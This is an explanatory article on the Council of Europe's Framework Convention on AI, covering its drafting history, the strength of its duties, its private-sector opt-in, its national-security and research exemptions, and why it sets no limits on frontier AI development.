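# The Council of Europe's AI convention as a precedent for binding AI treaties

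## What is the convention, and what does it oblige states to do?

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence (AI), formally titled "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", obliges governments to keep activities involving AI consistent with those three values. It is the first international AI treaty intended to be legally binding on states. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union (EU), although every EU country belongs to it. The convention is number 225 in the Council's treaty series. As of late October 2026 it was not in force.

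A state that signs the convention becomes a signatory. This declares its support but does not bind it to the treaty's duties. The state formally accepts those duties by ratifying, usually after a vote in its parliament, but they do not apply until enough others have ratified too. Article 30 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 March, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 July. A ratifying state becomes a Party only then, which is the treaty's term for a state (or the EU) that is bound by its duties.

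### From feasibility study to treaty

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry out the study, which CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020. According to a later Council of Europe summary, CAHAI wanted one binding instrument, either a convention or a framework convention, alongside non-binding ones. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text from 2022. CAI released a first version, the Zero Draft, on 30 June 2022 and a revised one in early 2023, made large changes in a July 2023 draft, and finished in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

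The EU and eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Individual governments' negotiating positions remain largely secret. For *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, compared the published drafts and asked the CAI's secretariat for the remaining papers, which it declined to release. Readers can therefore see what changed between drafts but seldom who wanted the change. The Council of Europe publishes a commentary with its treaties instead of negotiating records. The commentary on this convention, the Explanatory Report of the Council of Europe (2024), helps with interpretation but is not authoritative.

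The AI convention is a framework convention, a form the Council of Europe has seldom used. It sets out "broad core principles and values" and leaves states wide choice in how to carry them out, whereas an ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies. Stoyanova reports that CAHAI saw three advantages in the framework form: it would avoid detailed legal duties that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

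The convention became less concrete as a result. CAHAI's feasibility study for the Council of Europe had listed a right to refuse to deal with an AI system where dealing with it could harm human dignity, and a right to have a person review an AI system's decision. The Zero Draft also contained specific rights for people affected by AI, including access to the relevant records and human review. Most of these disappeared in July 2023, and the final text sets out obligations for states but no comparable list of rights for individuals.

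### The duties and how firm they are

The convention's full set of duties applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each Party chooses how to address the risks. The duties cover an AI system's whole life, from planning and data collection to retirement, with exemptions for national security, defence and most research.

The convention's most common wording is that each Party "shall adopt or maintain measures", which is less demanding than it looks. According to the Explanatory Report, a state can comply by passing new laws or applying existing ones, and either may be "equally sufficient". Administrative measures, guidance or case law can also be enough. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations; they wanted states to apply their existing ones to AI. A country with strong data protection and equality law may therefore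 have little to change.

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The drafters took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which had revised it in November 2023. The definition excludes simpler software that only executes rules people have written. It sets no threshold for size or capability, so a chatbot and a program that scores welfare claims both qualify.

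Article 4 requires each Party to have measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations. The wording is strong, but it covers only obligations the state already had. Article 5 deals with democracy, including the separation of powers, independent courts, fair access to public debate, and people's ability to form opinions freely. Its measures need only "seek to ensure" or "seek to protect", so the duty is to try. The Explanatory Report's examples include using better cybersecurity to protect an election from foreign interference.

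The convention then sets out its principles. Article 6 lets each Party implement them in a manner appropriate to its own legal system, and the other articles on the principles range from firm obligations to wording that barely obliges states to do anything.

| Article | Subject | Wording that sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | measures "to respect" them |
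| 8 | Transparency and oversight, including identification of AI-generated content | measures "to ensure" that "adequate" requirements exist |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts | measures "to ensure" both |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | measures "with a view to ensuring" equality and "aimed at overcoming inequalities" |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | measures "to ensure" protection and effective safeguards |
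| 12 | Reliability | "as appropriate, measures to promote" it |
| 13 | Safe innovation | each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" supervised test environments |

Article 13 is closer to an invitation than a duty, and even the firmer articles are somewhat flexible. For instance, the Explanatory Report makes labelling or watermarking of AI-generated content under Article 8 depend on whether the techniques are available and have proved effective, and disclosure has to be balanced against trade secrets and national security.

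Articles 14 and 15 come closest to giving individuals protections they can use. Suppose a welfare office refuses a benefit after an AI system scores the claim. The state must have measures that make the office document the system and give the claimant enough information to contest the decision. She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. If the system significantly affects her human rights, Article 15(1) also provides that the state "shall ensure" effective procedural safeguards.

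Each of these steps is conditional. The general duty to provide remedies applies only as far as a state's international obligations already require them. The documentation duty covers systems that could "significantly affect human rights". The information must be enough for people to contest a decision only if the system made that decision or "substantially informed" it. Each Party judges for itself what counts as significant or substantial. Stoyanova finds this inconsistent with human rights law, which generally requires a remedy for small interferences as well as large ones, though the procedure for small ones can be lighter.

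The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is weaker still. Under Article 15(2), a Party "shall seek to ensure" such notice, "as appropriate for the context". According to the Explanatory Report, a chatbot on a government website would probably require notice. Notice would not be required where it would defeat the purpose of police work, or where it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft gave any person a right to know and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The final text omits both.

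Risk management, in Article 16, is the most detailed part. Parties must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the system's intended use and the severity and probability of harm. They must apply repeatedly over the system's life and include monitoring and written documentation. Consulting the people affected and testing a system before its first use are required only "where appropriate". Article 16(3) also requires measures that "seek to ensure" an adequate response to harmful effects. On bans and moratoria, Article 16(4) requires only that a state assess the need for them. A state can meet these requirements by writing risk categories into regulation, leaving the assessment to developers and users of AI, or concentrating on certain kinds of system.

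Article 16 does not specify what a good assessment looks like. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers one procedure for public bodies and companies, consisting of an analysis of the system's context, consultation with those affected, the assessment itself, and a mitigation plan. In the context analysis, a team records what the system is for, what data it uses and whom it might affect, and looks for risk factors in its application, design and deployment. The team then estimates how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how probable it is. The answers determine how much further work is proportionate. HUDERIA is useful practical guidance, but it is non-binding, and its publishers state that it is not an aid to interpreting the convention. A Party may use another method as long as it meets the treaty's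 minimum requirements.

### Follow-up and enforcement

Once the convention is in force, representatives of the Parties will meet under Article 23 as a Conference of the Parties to exchange information, consider amendments and make recommendations on how to interpret the text. The recommendations are not binding, though Parties should take them into account in good faith. The treaty sets no timetable for meetings. The Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks for one.

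Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks of private companies' AI. The Conference of the Parties decides the format of the reports, but the treaty gives it no express power to reject a report or send anyone to verify it.

Day-to-day supervision therefore falls to the states. Under Article 26 each Party "shall establish or designate" at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. This wording is among the firmest in the convention, but it does not require a new agency. An existing data protection authority could do the job, and the Explanatory Report allows oversight functions inside a government department if they are independent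 enough. The Zero Draft would have required national supervisory authorities tasked with "overseeing and supervising compliance". Stoyanova traces how the negotiators replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms" in July 2023 and dropped supervision that December. She also notes that the commentary calls for independence from the executive and the legislature but does not mention independence from companies.

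Under Article 29, Parties that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or choose another peaceful means, which can include the Conference. A Party can withdraw at any time under Article 35. Withdrawal takes effect after the same kind of interval as entry into force, so notice received on 10 January would end the Party's duties on 1 May. The convention has no court of its own and provides for no international inspections or penalties.

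### Are the duties too vague to enforce?

Critics raised doubts about enforcement as soon as the first governments had signed. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird described the reporting duty as a vague compliance mechanism and saw "no strict enforcement criteria", which they thought could limit the treaty's effect. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, went further and doubted that an opt-in treaty was especially binding. The lawyers' objection is harder to answer than his, which would apply to every treaty, since states opt in to all of them.

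Stoyanova replies in part by questioning the assumption that general duties must be weaker than detailed ones. She compares the convention with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation, which sorts AI systems by level of risk and puts heavy requirements on the "high-risk" ones. The convention's first draft also had risk levels, but the negotiators removed them early on. Under the AI Act, a system used in a sensitive field such as asylum can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares for a human assessment. Someone then has to decide which tasks are narrow or merely preparatory, and how far the system, rather than the official, caused the risk. The convention's general duties apply without that sorting. Stoyanova concludes that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker.

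The argument holds for Article 4, which has no such threshold. It works less well for Articles 14 and 15, where, as Stoyanova herself says, the words "significantly" and "substantially" bring back the same sorting. The drafters relied on human rights law, with its detailed rules and long practice, to give the convention's abstract duties content. Stoyanova doubts that this law is yet specific enough about AI to do so, and hopes that the convention's principles will help it develop. Each body of law therefore depends, to some extent, on the other for detail. Her comparison of the drafts also supports the critics' view that the negotiations lowered the level of protection.

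None of this answers the other half of the objection, that nobody outside a state can make it comply. The most likely exception is an indirect route through the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints from individuals under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that one, so it could use the AI convention's principles to decide what respect for private life requires of a government that runs an AI system. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the court had not yet ruled on harm from such a system, and its closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. People also cannot use this route to complain about the United States, Canada or Japan, which took part in negotiating the AI convention but are outside the court's jurisdiction.

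## Does the convention bind private companies?

The convention places no duties on companies directly. It binds the states that join it, and the EU, and companies acquire duties only when one of these parties imposes them under its own law. How far states should have to impose such duties was among the most contentious questions in the negotiations. The negotiators settled this in Article 3(1), which treats companies working for a public authority differently from other companies.

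### How Article 3(1) works

Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors "acting on their behalf". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives both terms a broad meaning. A public authority is any public-law body at any level, from a supranational organisation to a town council, or any private person who exercises official powers. Companies act on an authority's behalf when, for example, they work under a contract with it. Stoyanova points out that this matches the general international rules on state responsibility, under which a state remains answerable for public powers it delegates. She sees room for dispute in borderline cases because the meaning of "public powers" is unclear.

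Article 3(1)(b) covers every other company. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from these companies' AI in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, remedies and risk-management duties, to private actors as well, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

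"Other appropriate measures" is a broad category. According to the Explanatory Report, a Party has to do more than acknowledge the risks, but "voluntary measures" are acceptable. A government could therefore rely at least partly on companies' voluntary promises, but it may not use this freedom to reduce its existing international human rights obligations.

A Party can amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolved. But the Explanatory Report does not limit amendments to stricter ones, so a new government could also loosen its country's commitments.

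Stoyanova finds the two choices hard to tell apart, since a state can use much the same mix of laws and guidance under either. The main difference is probably the standard by which others can judge the state. A Party that applies the chapters must show that it has measures on documentation, complaints and the other listed subjects for private AI too, while one that chose other measures must show only that it addresses the risks in keeping with the convention's general purpose.

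### The declarations so far

By 23 October 2026, Norway, the EU and Ukraine had made declarations, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway's declaration applies Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors without qualification.

The EU also applies the chapters, but "through the implementation of" its AI Act, and only to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Other EU law "may also" contribute. The convention will therefore probably not give companies there a separate set of duties. According to an EU text on joining the convention, published by EU Monitor, the scope and substance of the convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent", so some gaps are possible. If a system that the AI Act does not class as high-risk interfered with someone's rights, the EU might have to rely on its other laws to meet its commitment.

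Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. Its declaration otherwise repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b), so it does not show what Ukrainian companies will have to do.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed, but the database lists no declaration from any of them. A signatory can wait until it ratifies to make one. During the negotiations, all four wanted freedom to decide how to treat the private sector, which suggests that they would choose other measures.

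### One scoring system under three sets of rules

Suppose the convention is in force and Norway and two other states are Parties. Each country uses the same AI system to predict whether people will repay a loan, and in each country an applicant gets a low score and is refused a loan.

In the first country, a ministry offers housing loans and pays a contractor to run the system. Article 3(1)(a) applies, whatever the state has declared about the private sector. The applicant has the same conditional protections under Article 14 as a welfare claimant: documentation of the system, information for contesting a refusal, and a way to complain. The ministry cannot avoid these obligations on the ground that it does not own the software.

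The second applicant goes to a private bank in Norway. The bank lends its own money and exercises no public powers, so Article 3(1)(a) does not cover it. But Norway's declaration requires the state to have measures for private banks under the same chapters. The Norwegian law that puts those measures into effect determines what the applicant can demand from the bank.

The third applicant also goes to a private bank, but her state chose other measures. It still has to address risks such as discrimination by the bank's system. It could enforce its existing equality law, ask the financial regulator to issue guidance, or perhaps encourage banks to sign a voluntary code. The convention leaves it to her government whether she gets the same explanation as the Norwegian customer or none.

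### What the early drafts would have required

The negotiators started with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which would have required Parties to apply the treaty to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The public sector would have had some additional requirements.

The draft also defined three roles. An "artificial intelligence provider" was anyone who developed a system, or had one developed, to put it into service. An "artificial intelligence user" was a person or body using a system under its own authority. An "artificial intelligence subject" was a person whose rights or legal interests were affected by decisions that a system made or substantially informed. In the loan example, the bank would have been a user and the applicant a subject.

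States would have had to give people affected by AI several protections against private users as well as public ones. The applicant would have learned that the bank had used AI in its decision and could have asked for a human review. Where appropriate, the bank or the system's developer would also have had to give her a plain-language explanation. Domestic law would have set the grounds on which she could see the records.

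The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the three roles and the wording on public and private actors. It added an article on essential goods and services, including housing, employment and finance, but this article covered companies only to the extent that existing law already required them to respect human rights.

Stoyanova describes these early drafts as regulating private actors directly, though states would still have had to turn the treaty into domestic law before companies had any obligations under it. Unlike the final text, the drafts would have required states to apply the treaty's rules to companies.

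The July 2023 draft removed the three roles, the clause on public and private actors, and nearly all of the subjects' rights. The scope was still undecided in the December 2023 draft, which set out three options for it.

| Text | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | covered | covered on the same terms |
| Option B | covered | each Party takes "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
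| Option C | covered, by "all appropriate measures, including legislation" | covered, but each Party takes steps to "address progressively risks and impacts", in accordance with the convention's requirements |
| Final text, March 2024 | covered | each Party "shall address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's object and purpose, in a way that it declares |

The final clause combines the division in Option B with the "risks and impacts" of Option C. The negotiators left out "progressively", which would have let states act gradually. They also loosened the test for a state's action, which must now conform to the convention's object and purpose rather than its requirements.

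### What governments wanted

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the main positions from seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks. The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public-sector use of AI. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could accept rules for government contractors because the executive already had the authority to impose them.

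In mid-2023 the United States proposed an opt-in under which a Party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond AI systems used by or for the state (Euractiv, *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, 2023). If it declared nothing, the treaty would not cover private companies. The EU preferred an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. A government determined to exclude its companies could have done so under either model, but an opt-out would have required it to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty. Euractiv noted that an opt-in would spare governments this embarrassment.

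Negotiators were deadlocked for months over whether the treaty should apply to private companies. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's account of the January 2024 talks, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that did. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations, according to another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2024), but the final text did not include it.

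The EU could compromise because its AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the convention contained. Hoxtell also found that the Commission and many member states, including Germany and France, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text.

Hoxtell calls the outcome an opt-in and a victory for the American side. That is right about Chapters II to VI, which apply to private companies only if a state chooses to apply them. But the final text also obliges every Party to address the risks from private companies' use of AI and to declare how it will do so. Under the 2023 proposal, a state could have stayed silent and had no obligations regarding its private sector. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing the declaration.

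Much of this account depends on leaks and anonymous interviews. CAI's chair called breaches of confidentiality "unacceptable" in early 2023, saying delegates had to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The leaked Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains some governments' own words. Japan found the scope "unclear and too broad", and Switzerland wanted the treaty to take account of the different responsibilities of public and private actors. No comparable public record exists for the later stages, and it is not known which governments proposed Options A, B and C, or who conceded what in March 2024.

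### Civil society outside the drafting group

In September 2022, CAI decided that only potential Parties, meaning states and the EU, could join the group drafting the text, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the committee's next session. At that session, in January 2023, several observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked to join the group or at least to watch it work. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision.

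Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quoted a different account from Euractiv. Euractiv had reported that the United States asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public, and that the secretariat recorded a decision the committee never formally took. The official report contradicts the claim about the decision but does not mention who asked for the closed group.

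As a substitute, the chair offered the observers a plenary meeting before and after every drafting session and the chance to comment on each new text. By June, though, Euractiv was reporting plans for four or five informal drafting meetings and only one plenary before adoption. CAI eventually held more plenaries than that, but Hoxtell's interviewees still described having little time to comment, and civil society groups often had to repeat their written points aloud to be sure governments had noticed them. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), an early critique published on Verfassungsblog, argued that the closed drafting went against the committee's own terms of reference.

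There is little evidence that the closed group caused the weaker rules on companies. The group shut out industry too. Industry representatives, including Meta and Microsoft, largely limited their input because they could see early on that the treaty would cause them few problems. Their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared. The United States refused to accept binding rules for companies, and that would probably have been just as much of an obstacle with observers in the room.

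### Is the private sector clause a loophole?

The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, warned in its opinion on the draft that "a differentiated approach for the private sector creates a significant loophole", as PACE reported. The Assembly approved the opinion unanimously. It still welcomed the treaty, but strongly called on member states to apply it fully to private actors when they ratified. Of the two member states that have made declarations, Norway has done what the Assembly asked and Ukraine has not.

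Civil society groups made a similar argument. In *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) wrote that the challenges were "clearest in the private sector" and cited evidence from healthcare, hiring, credit and insurance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had representatives in the EU's delegation. It still raised concerns in March 2024 about the treaty's scope, clarity and lack of clear prohibitions, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a summary by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group.

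One reply is that no Party is free to ignore its companies. Stoyanova argues that Article 3(1)(b) gives states positive obligations, meaning they must protect people from harm by others, including by acting before the harm occurs. The European Convention on Human Rights reaches private companies in much the same indirect way. Critics who say the AI convention simply excludes the private sector are therefore wrong. But their practical concern remains, because a state can meet the duty partly with voluntary measures, and Ukraine's declaration suggests that it need not even announce which ones. Until such a state reports on what it has done, outsiders have little against which to judge its compliance.

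The other defence is that a stricter clause would have driven away the countries where much of the AI industry is based. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* quotes Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, who presented the treaty as a response to the need for a standard "supported by states in different continents". All five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay away later signed. In *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had commented on the drafts, called the treaty "a significant step forward" for global AI governance.

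This defence is plausible, although nobody can check whether the threats were serious. But the concession obtained only signatures, which do not oblige a government to do anything about its companies. Even if all five countries ratified, each could choose other measures, and an applicant turned down by a bank in one of them might notice no difference.

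## Does the convention limit frontier AI, and could limits be added later?

The convention covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but does not limit how capable a model may become or who may build one. Chatbots and agents built on such models meet the definition of an AI system in Article 2. No article sets a threshold for capability or computing power, requires a licence to train or release a model, bans any line of development, or provides for inspections of data centres.

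The drafters knew about frontier AI. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, they took account of a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and drew on the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They intended to regulate only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, not AI technologies "as such". A disaster caused by a frontier model would probably count as interference of this kind, since human rights law protects life. The treaty therefore covers these risks in principle but leaves each state to decide what to do about them.

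One passage in the commentary comes close to addressing how to control an advanced AI system. According to this passage, where AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, safeguards should include human oversight. Where appropriate, this oversight should guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to its human operator. AI safety researchers want much the same properties in advanced systems. But the passage is not binding, and it explains a duty to protect people affected by particular decisions.

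Earlier drafts contained more on safety. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that July, would have obliged states to ensure "adequate safety, security" and robustness requirements for the design and development of AI. Article 12 of the final text only requires measures to promote reliability, "as appropriate". The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from December, still included a duty to preserve health. It also included a duty to protect whistleblowers, in brackets because it was undecided. Neither duty has its own article in the final text. Losing the whistleblower clause matters for frontier AI because a company's employees may be the only people who know that an unreleased model is dangerous.

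### Exemptions for security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". According to the Explanatory Report, the exemption covers any type of organisation, so it can include a company that adapts a model for an intelligence agency. Other international law, including human rights law, still applies. The convention also covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems to the extent that their intended uses are civilian.

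This exemption became wider in the last months of negotiation. Three of the four options in the December 2023 draft covered only "essential" national security interests, and only if the activities complied with international law. The final text omits "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the activities comply.

Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry, the treaty covers the hospitals' use but not the ministry's military use.

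The research exemption is probably the most important one for frontier developers. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Zero Draft had no such exemption. The July 2023 draft introduced one that also covered research on released systems. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the final text that negotiators finished in March, narrowed the exemption to systems not yet available.

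### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company trains a powerful new model, uses it internally for several months and then releases it. Its home state is a Party and, like Norway, has chosen the convention's strictest option, which is to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies.

Article 3(3) exempts the company's work during training, however much computing power it uses and however capable the model becomes. Tests in a sealed environment are also exempt. The exemption would probably not cover a test of the model's persuasiveness on members of an online forum who did not know they were being tested, since this could interfere with their privacy and their freedom to form opinions. The treaty's rules could also apply to a test that let the model act on the open internet, where it might break into other people's computers.

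The company then gives the finished model to its own researchers. It is unclear whether the company has now "made available" the model, because neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report defines the phrase. The report's list of lifecycle stages pairs it with "supply", which suggests handing the system to someone else. But the treaty does not specify availability to the public or on the market, and the researchers are using the model. The EU's AI Act is clearer because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use.

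Whether the treaty applies also depends on what the staff do with the model. If they use it to design its successor, they are doing research on an unreleased system, which is probably exempt on either reading. If the personnel department uses it to rank job applicants, that is not research on an AI system, and the state would have good grounds to apply the articles on discrimination and remedies. The treaty is therefore unlikely to cover companies using their best models to build better ones, which is what most concerns many people who worry about rapid AI progress.

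When the company releases the model, the exemption ends, and the state's duties on transparency (Article 8) and risk management (Article 16) apply. According to the Explanatory Report, released systems should in principle comply "including in regard to their design and development", so the state can also examine how the company built the model. The testing that Article 16 requires "where appropriate" may include access for independent auditors. But a regulator relying only on the convention might have no basis for asking about the model until the company had finished it. In a state that chose "other appropriate measures" for its private sector, the company might not face these requirements even then.

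One duty still applies while the research exemption is in force. Under Article 25(2), Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about significant effects of AI, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. If the company told its government that the unreleased model could find serious flaws in banking software, the government would have to consider telling other Parties. This could be useful, but the article does not oblige the company to tell its government. It also sets no deadline, and a government could invoke national security to withhold the information.

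### How the bans disappeared

Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" only for uses of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A Party has nothing to assess if it considers no use incompatible, and even if it finds one, it can choose a measure milder than a moratorium or ban. The Explanatory Report advises states to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check whether other measures could reduce the risk, and to have a procedure for lifting a ban later.

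The Council of Europe's Zero Draft of June 2022 was much firmer. Article 12 required states to make developers and users of AI take "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures" for systems that posed a significant risk. Article 13 required states to provide for a moratorium or ban on systems whose risk was unacceptable and could not be reduced in any other way. Article 14 banned certain practices outright. Stoyanova counts these as three levels of risk, although the draft names only two, "significant" and "unacceptable", and lists the banned practices separately.

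The Council of Europe's Revised Zero Draft of 6 January 2023 no longer contained the risk levels or the list of banned practices. The provision on moratoria and bans lasted longer but became weaker.

| Text | What states would have to do | What a ban could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, June 2022 | ban the listed practices, and provide for bans on systems posing unacceptable risk | design, development and application |
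| Revised Zero Draft, January 2023 | provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban | "certain applications" |
| July 2023 draft | put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or other measures | "certain uses" |
| December 2023 draft | the same, in brackets | "certain uses" |
| Final text, March 2024 | assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measures | "certain uses" that the state considers incompatible with the treaty's values |

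The Zero Draft would not have been a frontier AI treaty either. It would mainly have banned government uses, such as identifying people or inferring their emotions from biometric data, along with social scoring that determines access to essential services. States were to identify risky systems by their "concrete applications", which is difficult for a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses. The appendix meant to explain the method contained only the words "Under development". Unlike the final text, however, the draft required states to have procedures for halting a system's development as well as its use.

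### What a treaty with limits would contain

Several researchers have proposed treaties aimed at frontier AI itself. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a "conditional" treaty that would allow development above a certain amount of computing power to continue only under strict oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, published a stricter draft the same year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders estimate were used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

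| | Council of Europe convention | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on development | none | strict oversight above a computing threshold | ban on training above 10^24 operations and on some AI research |
| Verification | national oversight bodies and reports by states | audits of models, security and company governance, overseen by a network of AI safety institutes | tracking of AI chips and checks on their use |
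| Response to violations | negotiation between Parties | the institutes could pause development | members could take protective action |

Both proposals start from computing power because outsiders can measure it before anyone knows what a model will do. The convention starts from effects on people's rights, which often become visible only after someone has used a system. A state could join both kinds of treaty without contradiction, but the proposals would be much harder to agree on than the convention. MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China leading a coalition whose members accept intrusive checks, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

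### Amending the convention or adding to it

States could try to write limits into the convention itself. Under Article 28, any Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties can propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals from the other two, and the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the text. An approved amendment enters into force 30 days after every Party has accepted it, so any Party can block it. This would include the United States or Japan if either became a Party, even though neither would have a vote in the Committee of Ministers as a non-member of the Council of Europe.

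The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes. The Zero Draft had included a faster procedure for technical detail, which would have let the Parties revise the appendix on risk assessment by unanimous decision. Revisions would have taken effect 30 days after notification, without a further round of national acceptances. The revised draft dropped both the appendix and the faster procedure.

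A separate instrument is the more realistic way to add limits. The preamble notes that "further instruments" may supplement the convention "to address specific issues", and Article 23 lets the Conference of the Parties consider supplementing it. A protocol, which is a separate treaty attached to an earlier one, would bind only the states that joined it. Reluctant Parties could stay out without stopping the others, but those that stayed out might include the countries where the leading developers are based.

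The Council of Europe has added a ban to a convention before. Its 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine set out general principles, and within a year the organisation opened for signature a protocol that prohibits cloning human beings. Agreement was easier in that case because no large industry depended on human cloning.

### Could the ozone treaties be repeated?

The best-known example of this approach is the protection of the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed states to cooperate and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol then required industrialised countries to freeze and later halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that did most of the damage. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force, so the AI convention's slow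 ratification is no legal reason to delay work on a protocol.

The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. The governments that adopted the Vienna Convention also called for further talks on a CFC protocol, and the convention itself includes a procedure for adopting protocols. The AI convention has only the sentence in its preamble and the brief mention in Article 23. The United States supported controls on CFCs, but in Strasbourg it refused to accept binding rules for its companies. CFC manufacturers could also expect to sell substitutes, while a company or government that gave up a more capable AI model would have no obvious way to replace the advantage it had lost.

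Membership would be another problem. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. China took no part in negotiating the AI convention, and under Article 31 it could join only after entry into force, by invitation and with the consent of every Party. It would be hard to persuade American negotiators to accept a protocol that limited frontier AI without China. A serious limit would also have to cover military models, which would be difficult because defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit.

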